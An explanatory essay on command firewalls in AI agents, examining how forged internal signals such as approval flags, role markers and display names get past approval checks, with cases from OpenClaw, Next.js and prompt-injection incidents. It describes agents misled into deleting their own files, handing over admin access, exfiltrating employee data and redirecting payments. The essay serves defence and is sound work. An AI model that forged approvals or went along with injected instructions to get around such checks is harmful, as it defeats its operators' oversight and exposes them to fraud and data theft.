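# Security of command firewalls in AI agents: how untrusted input that looks like an internal signal can pass approval checks

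## How an AI agent's software decides which commands may run

An AI agent is a language model, which only produces text, connected to ordinary software that acts on that text by opening files, sending messages, running programs or moving money. This software, called the runtime, builds the model's input, reads its output and carries out its commands. Each command starts as a tool call, a structured request from the model to run a named function with given arguments. Before the call runs, the part of the runtime called the command firewall allows it, denies it or escalates it to a person or an automated approver.

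A command firewall relies on messages that parts of the runtime send each other, such as a record that a manager has approved a payment. If the software or the model accepts such a message because it has the right form, without verifying where it came from, an outsider who can imitate that form may get a command past the check.

A command firewall examines the action a model has requested, whatever text led to it. The name is a descriptive label, and the research literature has no settled term. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) uses "guard", which can mean a policy engine, a data-loss filter or a person. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) uses the older terms "policy decision point" and "policy enforcement point". *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) separates a reference monitor, which intercepts the action,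 from a policy engine, which evaluates the rules. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a command named execpolicy for testing its rules. "AI firewalling" is a different technique, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes as software that sorts incoming text into malicious and regular. According to OpenAI, well-developed attacks usually get past this kind of filter because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie.

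### One payment, from email to audit log

For example, an AI office assistant at a small company might read the shared mailbox and pay invoices through the company's bank connection. The finance manager must approve every payment. A supplier emails an invoice for €1,800, and the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay any invoices that have come in.

The runtime combines the bookkeeper's request with the company's standing instructions and passes both to the model. The model outputs a tool call to read the mailbox. The firewall allows the call because reading mail is on its list of permitted actions, and the runtime fetches the supplier's email and adds its text to the model's input. Ordinary code handles all of this except the choice to read the mailbox, which the model makes. At this point, the runtime can still record where each piece of text actually came from, in a form the sender cannot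 alter.

The next step depends on the model's judgment, because no programmer wrote a rule for finding the account number in this supplier's layout. The model interprets the invoice and writes a tool call that names the payment function and fills in an account, an amount and an invoice number. If the email has misled the model, those arguments now contain the error.

Ordinary code then processes the model's output. According to Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, the model provider's service usually turns the generated text into a tool-call object, which gateways may translate between formats. The agent framework then parses the call again, looks up the function, and often compares the arguments with a schema, a list of the expected fields and their types. Several programs parse the same call, and their results can differ. The schema check can reject an amount written as a word, but it accepts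 any well-formed account number, including a thief's.

Then the call reaches the command firewall, which in its simplest form is ordinary code too. In OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for Codex, a rule lists the opening words of a command and attaches one of three outcomes: allow, prompt or forbidden. If several rules match, the strictest applies. An equivalent set for the office assistant might allow reading mail, prompt for approval of payments and forbid changes to the supplier register. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar general pattern, in which deny rules come first, allow rules clear low-risk actions, and a person decides the rest.

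The option to escalate is useful because whether a payment is legitimate often depends on what somebody intended, which nobody can fully write down in advance. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor placed at the host machine's input and output, argues that a check that can only release or refuse must therefore either block legitimate work or let attacks through.

Some firewalls use a language model as part of the check. In *AgentBouncer* (2026), a fixed profile settles the cases it covers, and a language model judges whether the task needs each remaining action and whether that action is safe. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now works similarly for many customers. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from August 14, 2026, new sessions on several plans would send each tool call through a model classifier instead of prompting the user.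 According to Anthropic's configuration reference, fixed rules that deny an action or ask the user about it apply before the classifier does.

The payment now stops at the approval gate, where a person or an automated approver must agree before it runs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found such gates in 15 production systems, out of 21 surveyed according to Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill's *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026). In most of the 15, each approval request covers a single command or call. The office assistant's approver is the finance manager, so this step relies on human judgment, but with an automated approver it would rely on model judgment again.

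Anthropic's case for letting a classifier approve commands rests on how people respond to approval prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of them. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than someone protecting their company's money, though the gap is very large. The classifier still let through about one dangerous command in nine. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) also points out, in its review of commercial agents, that users may have little or no say over how such a classifier decides.

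Once the finance manager agrees, the executor sends the €1,800. The executor is ordinary code that holds the bank credentials and carries out any call it receives. The audit log, also ordinary code, stores what happened. OpenAI (2026) lists user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and network decisions among the events recorded for Codex. In the systems that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz study, the guard itself writes the decision to the log. If the guard misreads a call, the log records the same error, and an auditor who relies on the log will find nothing wrong.

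### One stream of text and the signals around it

A conventional payment program stores the text of an email separately from the program's instructions. A language model has no such separation. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes its input as a single stream of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The stream contains the company's standing instructions (system text), the bookkeeper's request (user text), the supplier's email (tool output) and the model's own earlier output, one after another.

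Role markers are tokens or labels that divide the text a model reads by source, which can be the system, the user, the model itself or a tool. System text outranks user text, and the model should use tool output as information without obeying it. But the model learned this ranking in training, and no code enforces it inside the model. Ye and colleagues find that models infer roles from writing style as well as from the markers.

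Role markers are one kind of internal signal, meaning a message or field that the runtime's own parts use to communicate with each other. The office assistant would need at least three other kinds. System events report that something has happened inside the software, such as a scheduled payment run starting. Approval flags record that the finance manager has agreed to a payment. Session and sender identifiers link a message to a conversation and a person. In the model that Kodathala and colleagues use, each tool call has a context consisting of the person it acts for, the session, the agent's identifier, the time and the *claimed* origin, which is only as reliable as the component that verified it.

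An attacker may be able to pass as an agent's owner by changing a display name. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which researchers attacked working agents. Someone who did not own the agent changed their display name on the chat service Discord to the owner's name and opened a private channel. The agent took the name and tone as proof of ownership, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and handed over administrative access. One fix, from earlier work by Kodathala, is a gateway on a separate machine that binds every user message to an identity before the agent receives it.

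### Prompt injection and the attacker's position

Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that makes it act on an outsider's instructions. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for developers, defines it as text that attempts to override the AI's existing instructions. OpenAI describes a real example that outside researchers reported in 2025. An email that looked like routine office correspondence set out a task involving employee data. It stated that the recipient's assistant had full authorization to retrieve the data and should submit it to an outside address. In tests where the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails, the attack worked half the time.

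The agent wrongly treated a sentence about authorization in an email as authorization. OpenAI's fix uses a separate mechanism to detect when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, and then either shows the information to the user for confirmation or blocks the transfer. This does not depend on the model noticing the trick.

Such cases lead to the usual threat model for these systems, in which the attacker controls content that the agent reads, or can send it messages, but cannot change its code, tools or rules. Mellafe Zuvic writes that the adversary "controls content, not code". For the office assistant, this covers anyone who has the mailbox address. That person can send an invoice with a false account number, or write a paragraph that resembles a system event or an approval record, but cannot sign in as the finance manager or edit the register of suppliers.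 *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, makes a similar distinction and treats the agent itself as untrusted. The agent may request calls, but it may not change the policy or issue approvals.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz add two more powerful attackers. One runs a tool server and writes the descriptions and schemas of the tools it offers. The other controls a component between the model provider and the agent, and can rewrite calls in transit. The paper reports results for each position separately, because an attack that works from one may fail from another. This separation also seems right because a flaw that any stranger can exploit by email is a different sort of problem from one that requires a compromised gateway.

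Mellafe Zuvic reports how often models attempt an unauthorized action when injected text presents it as necessary for the user's task. In a sandbox test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%. Rates varied widely between models, and one flagship never attempted it. A command firewall could still have blocked every attempt. But a company choosing a model for high-volume invoice work would probably look at the cheaper group first.

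### Ideas from older computer security

Most of the tasks a command firewall must perform have had names since the 1970s and 1980s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes authentication, which verifies the identity of whoever makes a request, from authorization, which grants access. Checking that an email came from the supplier is authentication, while deciding that the bookkeeper may start a payment is authorization, and a request that passes either check can still fail the other.

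Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes what can happen when a program acts for two parties. A timesharing company had a compiler with permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. Hardy attributes this to the compiler having authority from both the company and the user, with no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file. Hardy favors using capabilities, where a capability is an unforgeable token that both identifies a resource and grants access to it. Users could then pass the compiler only files they were entitled to write.

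A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The office assistant can become one because the company gives it the power to pay, and a stranger's email supplies the account number. Mellafe Zuvic looked for this condition in the public code of three widely used toolkits: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer restrict which tools an agent has, but none of them, by default, checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails. In a test against a mock merchant system, LangChain's normal path carried out a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account.

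Mellafe Zuvic's fix, ScopeGate, denied the same call because the account was not in a verified set. The operator keeps that set outside the model's reach, and no part of it may come from model output, because the injection that corrupted the call could then corrupt the policy too.

The repair validates input with an allowlist, which accepts only listed values. A denylist rejects listed values and accepts the rest. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer allowlists because their mistakes are easier to notice. If an allowlist omits a supplier, it blocks a real invoice and the supplier complains, but if a denylist omits a fraudulent account, the payment goes through, quite possibly without anyone noticing. Similarly, an early version of ScopeGate rejected amounts above a ceiling but accepted a special value meaning "not a number", because that value is not above anything. The corrected version accepts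 only finite numbers within the permitted range.

Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage when the other checks fail. The office assistant doesn't need to edit the register of suppliers, so it should not have a tool for that. OpenAI makes the same point about a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. People will lie to the agent, so ordinary code should cap how much it can refund.

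Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Agents strain this principle when they reuse earlier decisions. Saltzer and Schroeder advise being skeptical of any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, yet *AgentBouncer* stores its model's decisions for the rest of a run, and Codex users can approve a type of action for a whole session. Both save work but depend on nothing relevant having changed since the first decision.

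The other is coverage, since a firewall that inspects tool calls covers only the actions an agent declares, as *Kairos* notes. If the office assistant could run scripts, a script might contact the bank directly, without a payment call for the firewall to check. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) ranks the available remedies by strength. Developers can place the check at the single point where the framework invokes tools. They can also scan the code for calls that bypass it, though the scan misses calls that the program constructs as it runs. The strongest remedy uses the operating system, either by intercepting actions in its kernel or by restricting the network so that tools can reach only the machine with the check, but it takes more work to integrate.

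Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, had already combined several of these demands in the reference monitor, which checks each reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, must always run, and must be small enough that its analysis and tests can be shown to be complete. A short rule file can plausibly meet the third requirement, and *Agenra* goes further by running its checks in a compiled core whose functions have mathematical proofs. A classifier built on a language model cannot currently meet that requirement, so the evidence for one consists of rates, such as 89% of dangerous commands blocked.

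Anderson stated that the reference monitor assumes, rather than provides, positive identification of all users at all times and protected communication between users and the system. Saltzer and Schroeder also note that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. An Air Force installation could come close to meeting these requirements with cleared staff, guarded terminals and encrypted lines. The supplier's email reaches the office assistant's model without a login to identify the sender, who can write anything in it about who sent it or who approved it.

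## Trusting a message for its format or for its source

Suppose the office assistant's runtime writes each approval into the model's input as a line in a fixed layout, with the manager's name, the invoice number and the word "approved". A supplier who has seen the layout can type the same line at the bottom of an invoice. If the model or the command firewall then treats the payment as approved, it is trusting by format, which means treating input as coming from a trusted source because it looks like input from that source.

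If an outsider who knows the format but has no password or key could write a message that the component would accept, the component is trusting the message for its format. It has no evidence of where the message came from, because such evidence must be recorded or verified by something the sender cannot alter. A more complicated format doesn't help much, because an outsider can copy that too.

The attack can be written as a short argument:

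1. A component acts on messages of form F.
2. It assumes that only trusted parts of the system produce F.
3. An outsider can place F in the same channel.
4. So the outsider gains the authority that the component attaches to F.

Developers tend to leave Premise 2 unwritten. It may be true at first and become false when somebody connects the component to a public mailbox.

The conclusion depends on all three premises, so a fix only has to remove one. Developers can remove premise 1 by deleting the signal and giving the component the information it needs in some other way. They can remove premise 2 by making the component require evidence of origin with every message. They can remove premise 3 by moving the signals to a channel that outsiders cannot write to, or by stripping F from all outside input. Stripping is usually the most fragile fix, because the filter has to recognize every variant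 of F and cover every input path.

Other measures limit the authority in line 4 without changing the premises. If the assistant can pay at most €2,000 a day, a forged approval can cost the company no more than that.

### Telephone tones, database queries and a web framework

In-band signaling means sending control signals through the same channel as the content. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, compares it with the way language models take their input. It also tells of a theater actor who slipped a promise of marriage into a colleague's copy of the script, which the colleague then spoke on set. Whether the promise binds anyone depends on who wrote the line, and the audience cannot tell that from hearing it.

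The US telephone network had the same problem. Exchanges marked a long-distance line as idle by sending a 2,600-hertz tone over the same line that carried callers' voices. Schneier (2024) recounts in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* that in the 1960s people could make free calls by playing this tone into an AT&T pay phone, and that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced it. The equipment responded to the tone regardless of who made it. Some callers accidentally disconnected themselves by whistling while they waited for an answer.

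AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but according to Schneier, none of this could fix the general problem. Each measure replaced one F with another and left all three premises in place. Secrecy was also unlikely to work, because Bell engineers had published the frequencies in a technical journal by 1960. Signaling System 7 (SS7), which became a standard in the 1980s, fixed the problem by carrying control commands on a separate channel. That removed premise 3, since a caller whistling into the phone could no longer reach the control channel.

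SS7, which carries phone signalling on a separate channel, also relied on the assumption that everyone with access could be trusted. EFF, the US digital rights group, explains that large telecoms all trusted each other when engineers designed SS7, and that modern authentication was not yet widely used. Today a company can reach the network through a telecom or a roaming hub. Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection*, an investigation into covert location tracking, found that weak screening of traffic between operators let attackers send surveillance messages along trusted operators' routes. A message's arrival on a separate channel is therefore evidence of its origin only while outsiders cannot write to that channel, and the number of parties with access tends to grow.

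SQL injection exploits the equivalent error in databases. Programs query databases in SQL, and a carelessly written website builds each query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL. The database runs the whole line as if the programmer had written it, so a visitor who types SQL syntax instead of a name can run commands with the website's access to the data.

Parameterized queries fix this flaw. The program sends the database a query with gaps and supplies the visitor's text separately as values to fill them. The database determines the query's structure only from the query with gaps, so nothing in a value can become a command. This removes premise 3, because visitors can no longer place text where the database looks for syntax. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, dates the first descriptions of SQL injection to the 1990s and its peak to around 2010.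 Websites now rarely have the flaw, after a decade of break-ins pushed developers toward safer defaults.

The third case is closer to a command firewall, because the forged message was a signal that a check had already happened. Next.js is a framework for building websites. A Next.js site can run code called middleware on each incoming request before it produces a page, and some sites use middleware to check that the visitor has logged in. Middleware can also request a page from the same site, which would trigger the middleware again and could create an endless loop. To prevent this, Next.js used an internal header, a labeled line at the top of a web request, to signal that the middleware had already run. An outsider could add this header to an ordinary request, and Next.js would then skip the middleware, including any login check in it.

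GitHub's *Authorization Bypass in Next.js Middleware* (2025) rates this flaw, CVE-2025-29927, 9.1 out of 10 for severity. It exposed sites that did their authorization in middleware. Vercel's *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025) says the company does not recommend middleware as a page's only protection. If a site had a second check behind the middleware, that check would still have run.

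Vercel advised site owners who could not upgrade to block outside requests carrying the header before they reached the server, which removes premise 3. Its patch made Next.js validate the header and discard it if validation failed, which removes premise 2. Sites on Vercel's own hosting were never vulnerable because a separate system handles routing there, a protection Vercel calls incidental. Because the same website code was safe on one host and vulnerable on another, a developer who read only that code might have had little chance of noticing the problem.

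Vercel's *CVE-2025-30218* describes a weakness in the patch itself. Next.js validated the header with a random identifier, but reused that identifier across many requests and attached it to every request that middleware sent, including those to other companies' servers. An attacker who controlled one of those servers would have received it. Vercel rated the severity as low because few attackers would be in that position. Vercel had already planned to delete the loop-prevention logic from middleware, and the discovery sped that up. Deleting the logic removes premise 1, because an attacker then gains nothing by forging the header.

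### The standard weakness classes

MITRE, a US nonprofit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalog of software errors. Its closest entry to trusting a message for its format is *CWE-807*, "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision". It covers any protection that depends on the existence or value of an input that an untrusted person can change.

One of its examples is a medical records program that asks for a password unless the browser sends a cookie, a small stored value, showing that the user has already logged in. The programmer expects only a successful login to create the cookie, but visitors control their own browsers and can create it themselves. MITRE lists real products with the same flaw, including a dating application and a content management system that gave administrator rights to anyone with the right cookie. As with the Next.js header, the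 medical program skips a check because the cookie indicates that the check has already taken place.

MITRE's *CWE-290*, "Authentication Bypass by Spoofing", is narrower and concerns false identity. In its examples, a program accepts a request because it bears a trusted network address, which the sender filled in. The display name that fooled an agent on Discord also fits this category. MITRE adds that replies go to the forged address, so an attacker who needs to read them has to intercept them. Checking the address therefore helps somewhat, but it should not be the only check.

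MITRE's *CWE-501*, "Trust Boundary Violation", covers programs that mix trusted and untrusted data in one structure. In its example, a web application saves the username from a request in its session record before checking that the user has logged in. Other code may later treat that name as verified. The class describes the conditions for premise 3, in which outsiders' data and the system's own data share a place. Such a weakness can exist for years before anyone exploits it.

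People don't always file flaws under these classes. GitHub lists the Next.js flaw under CWE-285 (improper authorization) and CWE-863 (incorrect authorization), which describe the flaw's result. A researcher who searched vulnerability records for CWE-807 or CWE-290 to count cases of trust by format would therefore miss it.

### Confused deputies, persuasion and stolen credentials

A confused deputy can misuse its authority even when it knows exactly who is asking. In Hardy's compiler case, nobody forged anything, and better identification of the user would not have protected the billing file. Capabilities fix that problem, but a system that trusts messages for their format needs evidence of where they came from.

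The two often occur together, as when a forged approval line leads the office assistant to use the company's bank access for a thief. MITRE's *CWE-441*, the catalog's entry for confused deputies, covers programs that forward a request without preserving its original source. The next program then has little besides the format to judge the request by.

Someone can persuade a model without pretending to be anyone else. Schneier mentions a car dealership's chatbot that somebody talked into selling a car for $1, which a person could do while openly writing as a customer. This error is separate from mistaking who sent a message. If every piece of text had a correct label of origin that the model always read and understood, a fake system message would stop working because its label would show its real source, but a good sob story might work as well as before.

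Some attacks both mislead a model about a message's source and persuade it with the message's content. In OpenAI's example, a correct label would have marked the email's statement about authorization as coming from a stranger, but a model could still have believed it. Reliable labels would probably make attacks like this one less effective but not prevent them all.

A check can work as designed and still approve a request made with stolen credentials. If a thief enters the finance manager's password, the approval page correctly verifies the password but wrongly accepts the thief as the manager. The check relies on only the manager knowing the password, so the company can fix the problem by revoking it and issuing a new one. When a system trusts a message for its format, there is no secret to revoke, because the attacker never needed one. The leaked Next.js identifier was a revocable secret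 like the password, although the patch had introduced it to fix a case of trust by format.

### What counts as evidence of origin

A separate channel is the simplest evidence of a message's source. If approvals reach the firewall through a connection that only the approval page can open, a message's arrival on that connection is evidence that it came from the page. As SS7 shows, somebody then has to keep track of who can open the connection.

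The second kind is a server-side record, which MITRE recommends over any record the user holds. When the finance manager logs in and approves the invoice, the approval page writes a row in the runtime's database. The firewall looks up that row before the payment runs. It ignores any statement about approval in the email or the model's output, which removes premise 1 for every message an outsider can send. The protection depends on the rules for who may write to the table, and a tool that lets the agent edit the database would undo it.

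Sometimes the information has to travel through places that outsiders can reach. MITRE then advises a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that a program computes from a message and a secret key. The usual kind is HMAC, which builds the tag from an ordinary hash function H:

HMAC(K, m) = H( (K′ ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K′ ⊕ ipad) ‖ m ) )

Here m is the message and K′ is the key K, padded with zeros to the block length of the hash function (a key longer than a block goes through H first). The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit with exclusive or, ‖ joins them end to end, and opad and ipad are two published constants. The formula applies H twice because, with many common hash functions, an attacker who saw the simpler tag H(K ‖ m) could add text to the end of the message and compute a valid tag for the longer version without knowing K.

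The receiver has the same key, recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the result differs from the tag it received. The format can be public, because an outsider who knows the layout, the hash function and both constants still cannot produce the tag without K. The message therefore passes the test that the supplier's typed approval line failed. This removes premise 2, because the receiver no longer relies on any assumption about who produces F.

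A tag over the words "payment approved" would be nearly useless, since anyone who obtained a copy could attach it to any payment. The tag for an approval should cover at least

t = HMAC(K, s ‖ n ‖ a)

where s identifies the session, n is a nonce (a number that the system uses once) and a is the exact action, down to the account and the amount. Without s, an approval from one conversation would be valid in another. Without n, one approval could release the same payment twice. The receiver must remember which nonces it has seen, or else issue the nonce itself when it asks for the approval and accept only that one. The fields also need fixed lengths, or a stated length in front of each. Otherwise two different sets of fields could join into the same string and share a tag.

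A valid tag proves that somebody with the key computed it over these exact bytes. Every component that can check a tag can also forge one, because both jobs use the same key. Digital signatures avoid this by signing with a private key and checking with a public one. They may suit a system where many components need to verify approvals and only one should issue them. With either method, ordinary code has to do the checking, because a language model cannot be relied on to compute a hash, and a forged tag might look as convincing to it as a real one.

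### Secret delimiters, replays and mixed messages

Some developers generate a secret random string, place it before and after each email in the prompt, and instruct the model to treat everything in between as information only. The supplier cannot guess the string and so cannot fake the end of the email. For a parser written in ordinary code, the string would be good evidence of where the email ends, provided it is long and new each time, because the parser can follow a rule that everything up to the second copy is email.

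The model has no such rule. Injected text can stay inside the delimiters and still influence what the model does. Ye and colleagues found that models infer roles from writing style, which is a reason to expect this. Reserving special tokens for role markers makes the boundary harder to fake but does not solve this problem. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking the data sections of a prompt made injection harder, so delimiters seem worth using as long as nobody relies on them.

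The secret can also leak. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the catalog's entry for prompts built from outside data, gives the example of a joke-telling agent whose instructions contain a secret token. A user asks about the secret, and the agent includes it in a joke. MITRE first suggests telling the model to refuse such requests, then redesigning the system so that the instructions contain no secrets. The second suggestion is much better because the first relies on the same model that just revealed the token. A delimiter must be in the prompt to work, so a developer can't remove it and can only limit the damage from a leak by using a new one for each request. The Next.js identifier shows the risk of reuse, even in ordinary code.

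A replayed message is harder to classify. Suppose the finance manager approves the €1,800 payment, the system attaches a valid tag without a nonce, and an outsider sends an unchanged copy of the message a week later. The outsider could not have written the message, so the receiver isn't simply trusting its format. But the receiver infers from the genuine tag that the manager is approving something now, although the tag is evidence only of who made the message, not of when or for which occasion. A nonce and a session identifier supply the missing evidence. The tag should cover both so that the outsider can't change them without invalidating it.

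The hardest case for any labeling scheme is a genuine internal message that contains an outsider's words. When mail arrives from the supplier, the office assistant's runtime might create a system event that includes the subject line, which the supplier wrote. If the runtime puts a message authentication code (MAC) on the whole event, the MAC will verify, and a component that trusts everything in a verified event will follow any instructions the supplier put in the subject line.

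MITRE's CWE-501 describes this mixing of trusted and untrusted data, which leads programmers to lose track of what they have validated. The abuse of SS7 was similar, because the messages travelled over operators' genuine routes but served somebody else. The fix is to record the origin of each field instead of each message. The event's type is then attributed to the runtime, its subject line to the supplier, and any text that combines the two to the supplier. These records are tedious to maintain because every step that copies, summarizes or reformats the event has to carry them along. A model's summary of an email also has no clear boundary between the two sources.

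### The objection from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that it is dangerous to expect, by analogy with SQL injection, that someone will eventually invent a parameterized query for prompts. A database engine carries out instructions, whereas it stores data or uses it in a query. Parameterized queries work because they enforce this existing distinction. A language model has no such distinction to enforce because it only predicts the next token from a single stream of text.

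David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix because models don't inherently distinguish instructions from data, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Detecting injections, training models to prioritise instructions over data, and marking the data are all attempts to add that distinction. Developers who learned security from web applications may assume a patch exists, build models into a wide range of applications, and repeat the wave of breaches that SQL injection caused.

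Schneier had made much the same point in 2024. He argued that mixing data and commands is part of what makes a model useful, because people want its behavior to change with what it reads. He still expected that some researcher would one day separate the data and command paths.

MITRE is more optimistic. It files the prompt weakness under command injection, the same family as the older flaws, and rates cleaning the input as a highly effective repair. That rating looks right for narrow fields but far too generous for free text. In MITRE's own example, the program expects two catalog numbers, so a few lines of code can reject any other input. An assistant that reads email cannot do this, because an email may legitimately contain any sentence, including one that looks like an instruction. David C similarly warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase.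 For agents, the most important case is injection through third-party material, which MITRE notes may have a different root cause.

The analogy correctly describes the problem. A model acts on text that reads like an instruction, nothing inside the model guarantees that the text came from someone entitled to instruct it, and outsiders can put text into its input. But the analogy doesn't show how to fix the model itself, because developers cannot strictly remove any of these three conditions there. Training lowers the rate at which attacks succeed, as the differences among the models that Mellafe Zuvic tested suggest, but it doesn't provide the guarantee of a query that cannot fail in this way.

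The older repair still works outside the model because the runtime is ordinary code. It can keep an approval, a session identifier and a sender's identity in separate fields that email text cannot enter, much as a database keeps values separate from syntax. The supplier's forged approval line may still lead the model to request the payment, but the firewall will check for a record of the manager's approval and find none.

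Even perfect separation of commands from data doesn't ensure that the data is correct. A parameterized query will still store a false address, and a well-built runtime will still pass on a thief's account number that the model copied from an invoice. ScopeGate's verified set of accounts addresses this problem, but a MAC would not.

David C puts most weight on limits of this kind, where ordinary code restricts what the system can do, whatever the model has read. One rule, from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing information from some party should have only that party's privileges. This leaves the premises in place and limits the authority in line 4. If the rule were applied strictly, the office assistant would lose the power to pay as soon as it opened a supplier's email. That would be safe, but it would defeat the purpose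 of buying the assistant. The company could let the assistant draft the payment and leave the manager to release it. David C accepts that some tasks can't be done under the rule, and says that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

All of this assumes that outsiders can't write to the runtime's own fields, but in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, they could write to some of them.

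## Approval flags and system events that outsiders could write

People run OpenClaw on their own machines and talk to it through chat services such as Telegram, Slack and Discord. It first appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, took its current name in late January 2026, and collected more than 100,000 stars on GitHub within weeks. Its code and its security advisories, which describe flaws and their fixes, are public, so readers can trace trust by format through the runtime code line by line.

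*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how OpenClaw's parts fit together. The gateway is the central program, which authenticates everything that connects to it and passes messages along. The node host is the executor, which carries out commands on the user's machine where it runs. Inside the gateway, an approval manager keeps a record of each command awaiting a person's decision. If the office assistant ran on OpenClaw, the gateway might run on an office server and the node host on the bookkeeper's computer.

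### A request that carried its own approval

Until February 2026, when a command needed approval, the client (the agent's own tool or a command-line program) had the gateway ask the user and waited for the answer. The client then sent the command with extra fields reporting that the user had agreed. The gateway passed the command and these fields to the node host, which skipped its approval step when it found the fields.

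The gateway recorded the user's answer but did not check the command against it, so a client could skip the question and send the command with the approval fields already filled in. This flaw is CVE-2026-28466, described in GCVE's *GHSA-GV46-4XFQ-JV58* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's own advisory. The node host acted on a field that its developers assumed only approved requests would contain, but any client could add it.

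The attacker needed valid gateway credentials, such as a leaked or shared gateway token, or the token of a paired device with write permission. Being able to email the agent was not enough. OpenClaw has a separate permission for answering approval requests, but the flaw let clients with only write permission approve their own requests. An attacker could then run any command on connected node hosts that accept commands, which might be developers' workstations or the servers that build a company's software. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw in *CVE-2026-28466* (2026) at 9.4 out of 10 under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and 9.9 under version 3.

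The credentials may have been easier to get than that precondition suggests, because the agent that held them could also read strangers' messages. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a neighboring flaw in which a tool call could name the address of the gateway to contact. The software sent its token when it connected, so a misled model could deliver the token to an outsider's server. OpenClaw fixed this by accepting only the local machine and the address in the operator's configuration. In the paper's attack chain, the thief then uses the token to rewrite the node host's approval settings through the gateway, a route that OpenClaw also closed. The paper files this last step under the advisory for CVE-2026-28466, but the commit it analyzes is not among the four that the advisory lists. On a version that also had the approval-field flaw, a stolen token would have been enough to exploit that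 flaw too.

The advisory rates the approval bypass as critical, though it may not count as a security flaw under OpenClaw's own rules. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* documentation, anyone who authenticates to the gateway is a trusted operator, and approvals reduce accidents without forming a security boundary between users. Under those rules, a client that skips the prompt is a trusted user bypassing a safeguard against accidents. The critical rating still seems right, because someone who holds a leaked token is not the operator.

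### Why a record works better than a filter

The fix in release 2026.2.14 is in the gateway, which removes the approval fields from every incoming command. It restores them only if the request names an approval record that the gateway holds and the details match. The gateway also forwards only the parameters on a fixed list.

In OpenClaw's patch *fix(gateway): bind system.run approvals to exec approvals*, the gateway looks up the approval record and rejects the request if the record does not exist, has expired or belongs to another client. It also rejects the request if the command, working directory, agent or session differs from the record. If everything matches, the gateway takes the decision from the record and ignores the one the caller sent. In one of the patch's tests, a client with a one-time approval claims a permanent one, and the node host still receives a one-time approval.

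After this change, an approval field from a client only causes the system to look up the server-side record of that approval. An attacker can read the source code and copy the field's format exactly, but that doesn't create a record showing approval. MITRE recommends this kind of server-side record, and with it premise 1 no longer holds for anything a client writes.

If the developers had only deleted the two fields by name, they would also have removed real approvals, which honest clients reported in the same fields. The gateway would still have needed another way to tell the node host about those approvals. A filter like this is also a denylist, so it would let through any field with the same effect that someone added later. The fixed list of parameters is an allowlist, so it blocks a new field until someone decides that clients should be able to set it.

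The repair still leaves the node host dependent on the gateway. The advisory describes no change to the node host, so the host presumably still acts on any approval fields it receives, which is safe only while the gateway alone can send it commands. The first version of the patch also still let the gateway accept a claim of one-time approval if an approval request timed out without an answer, but only from a client with permission to handle approvals.

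OpenClaw had already fixed a flaw in release 2026.2.2 that let unauthorized clients write to the record. According to GitLab's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* (2026), a client without approval permission could approve a waiting command by typing the built-in approval command into the chat. Direct approval requests went through a permission check, but the chat route relayed the command through an internal client with higher privileges, making the gateway a confused deputy. Looking up the record would not have caught this, because the record was real and the only problem was that the person who approved the command lacked permission. The gateway should check the permissions of whoever typed the message, whatever program relays it.

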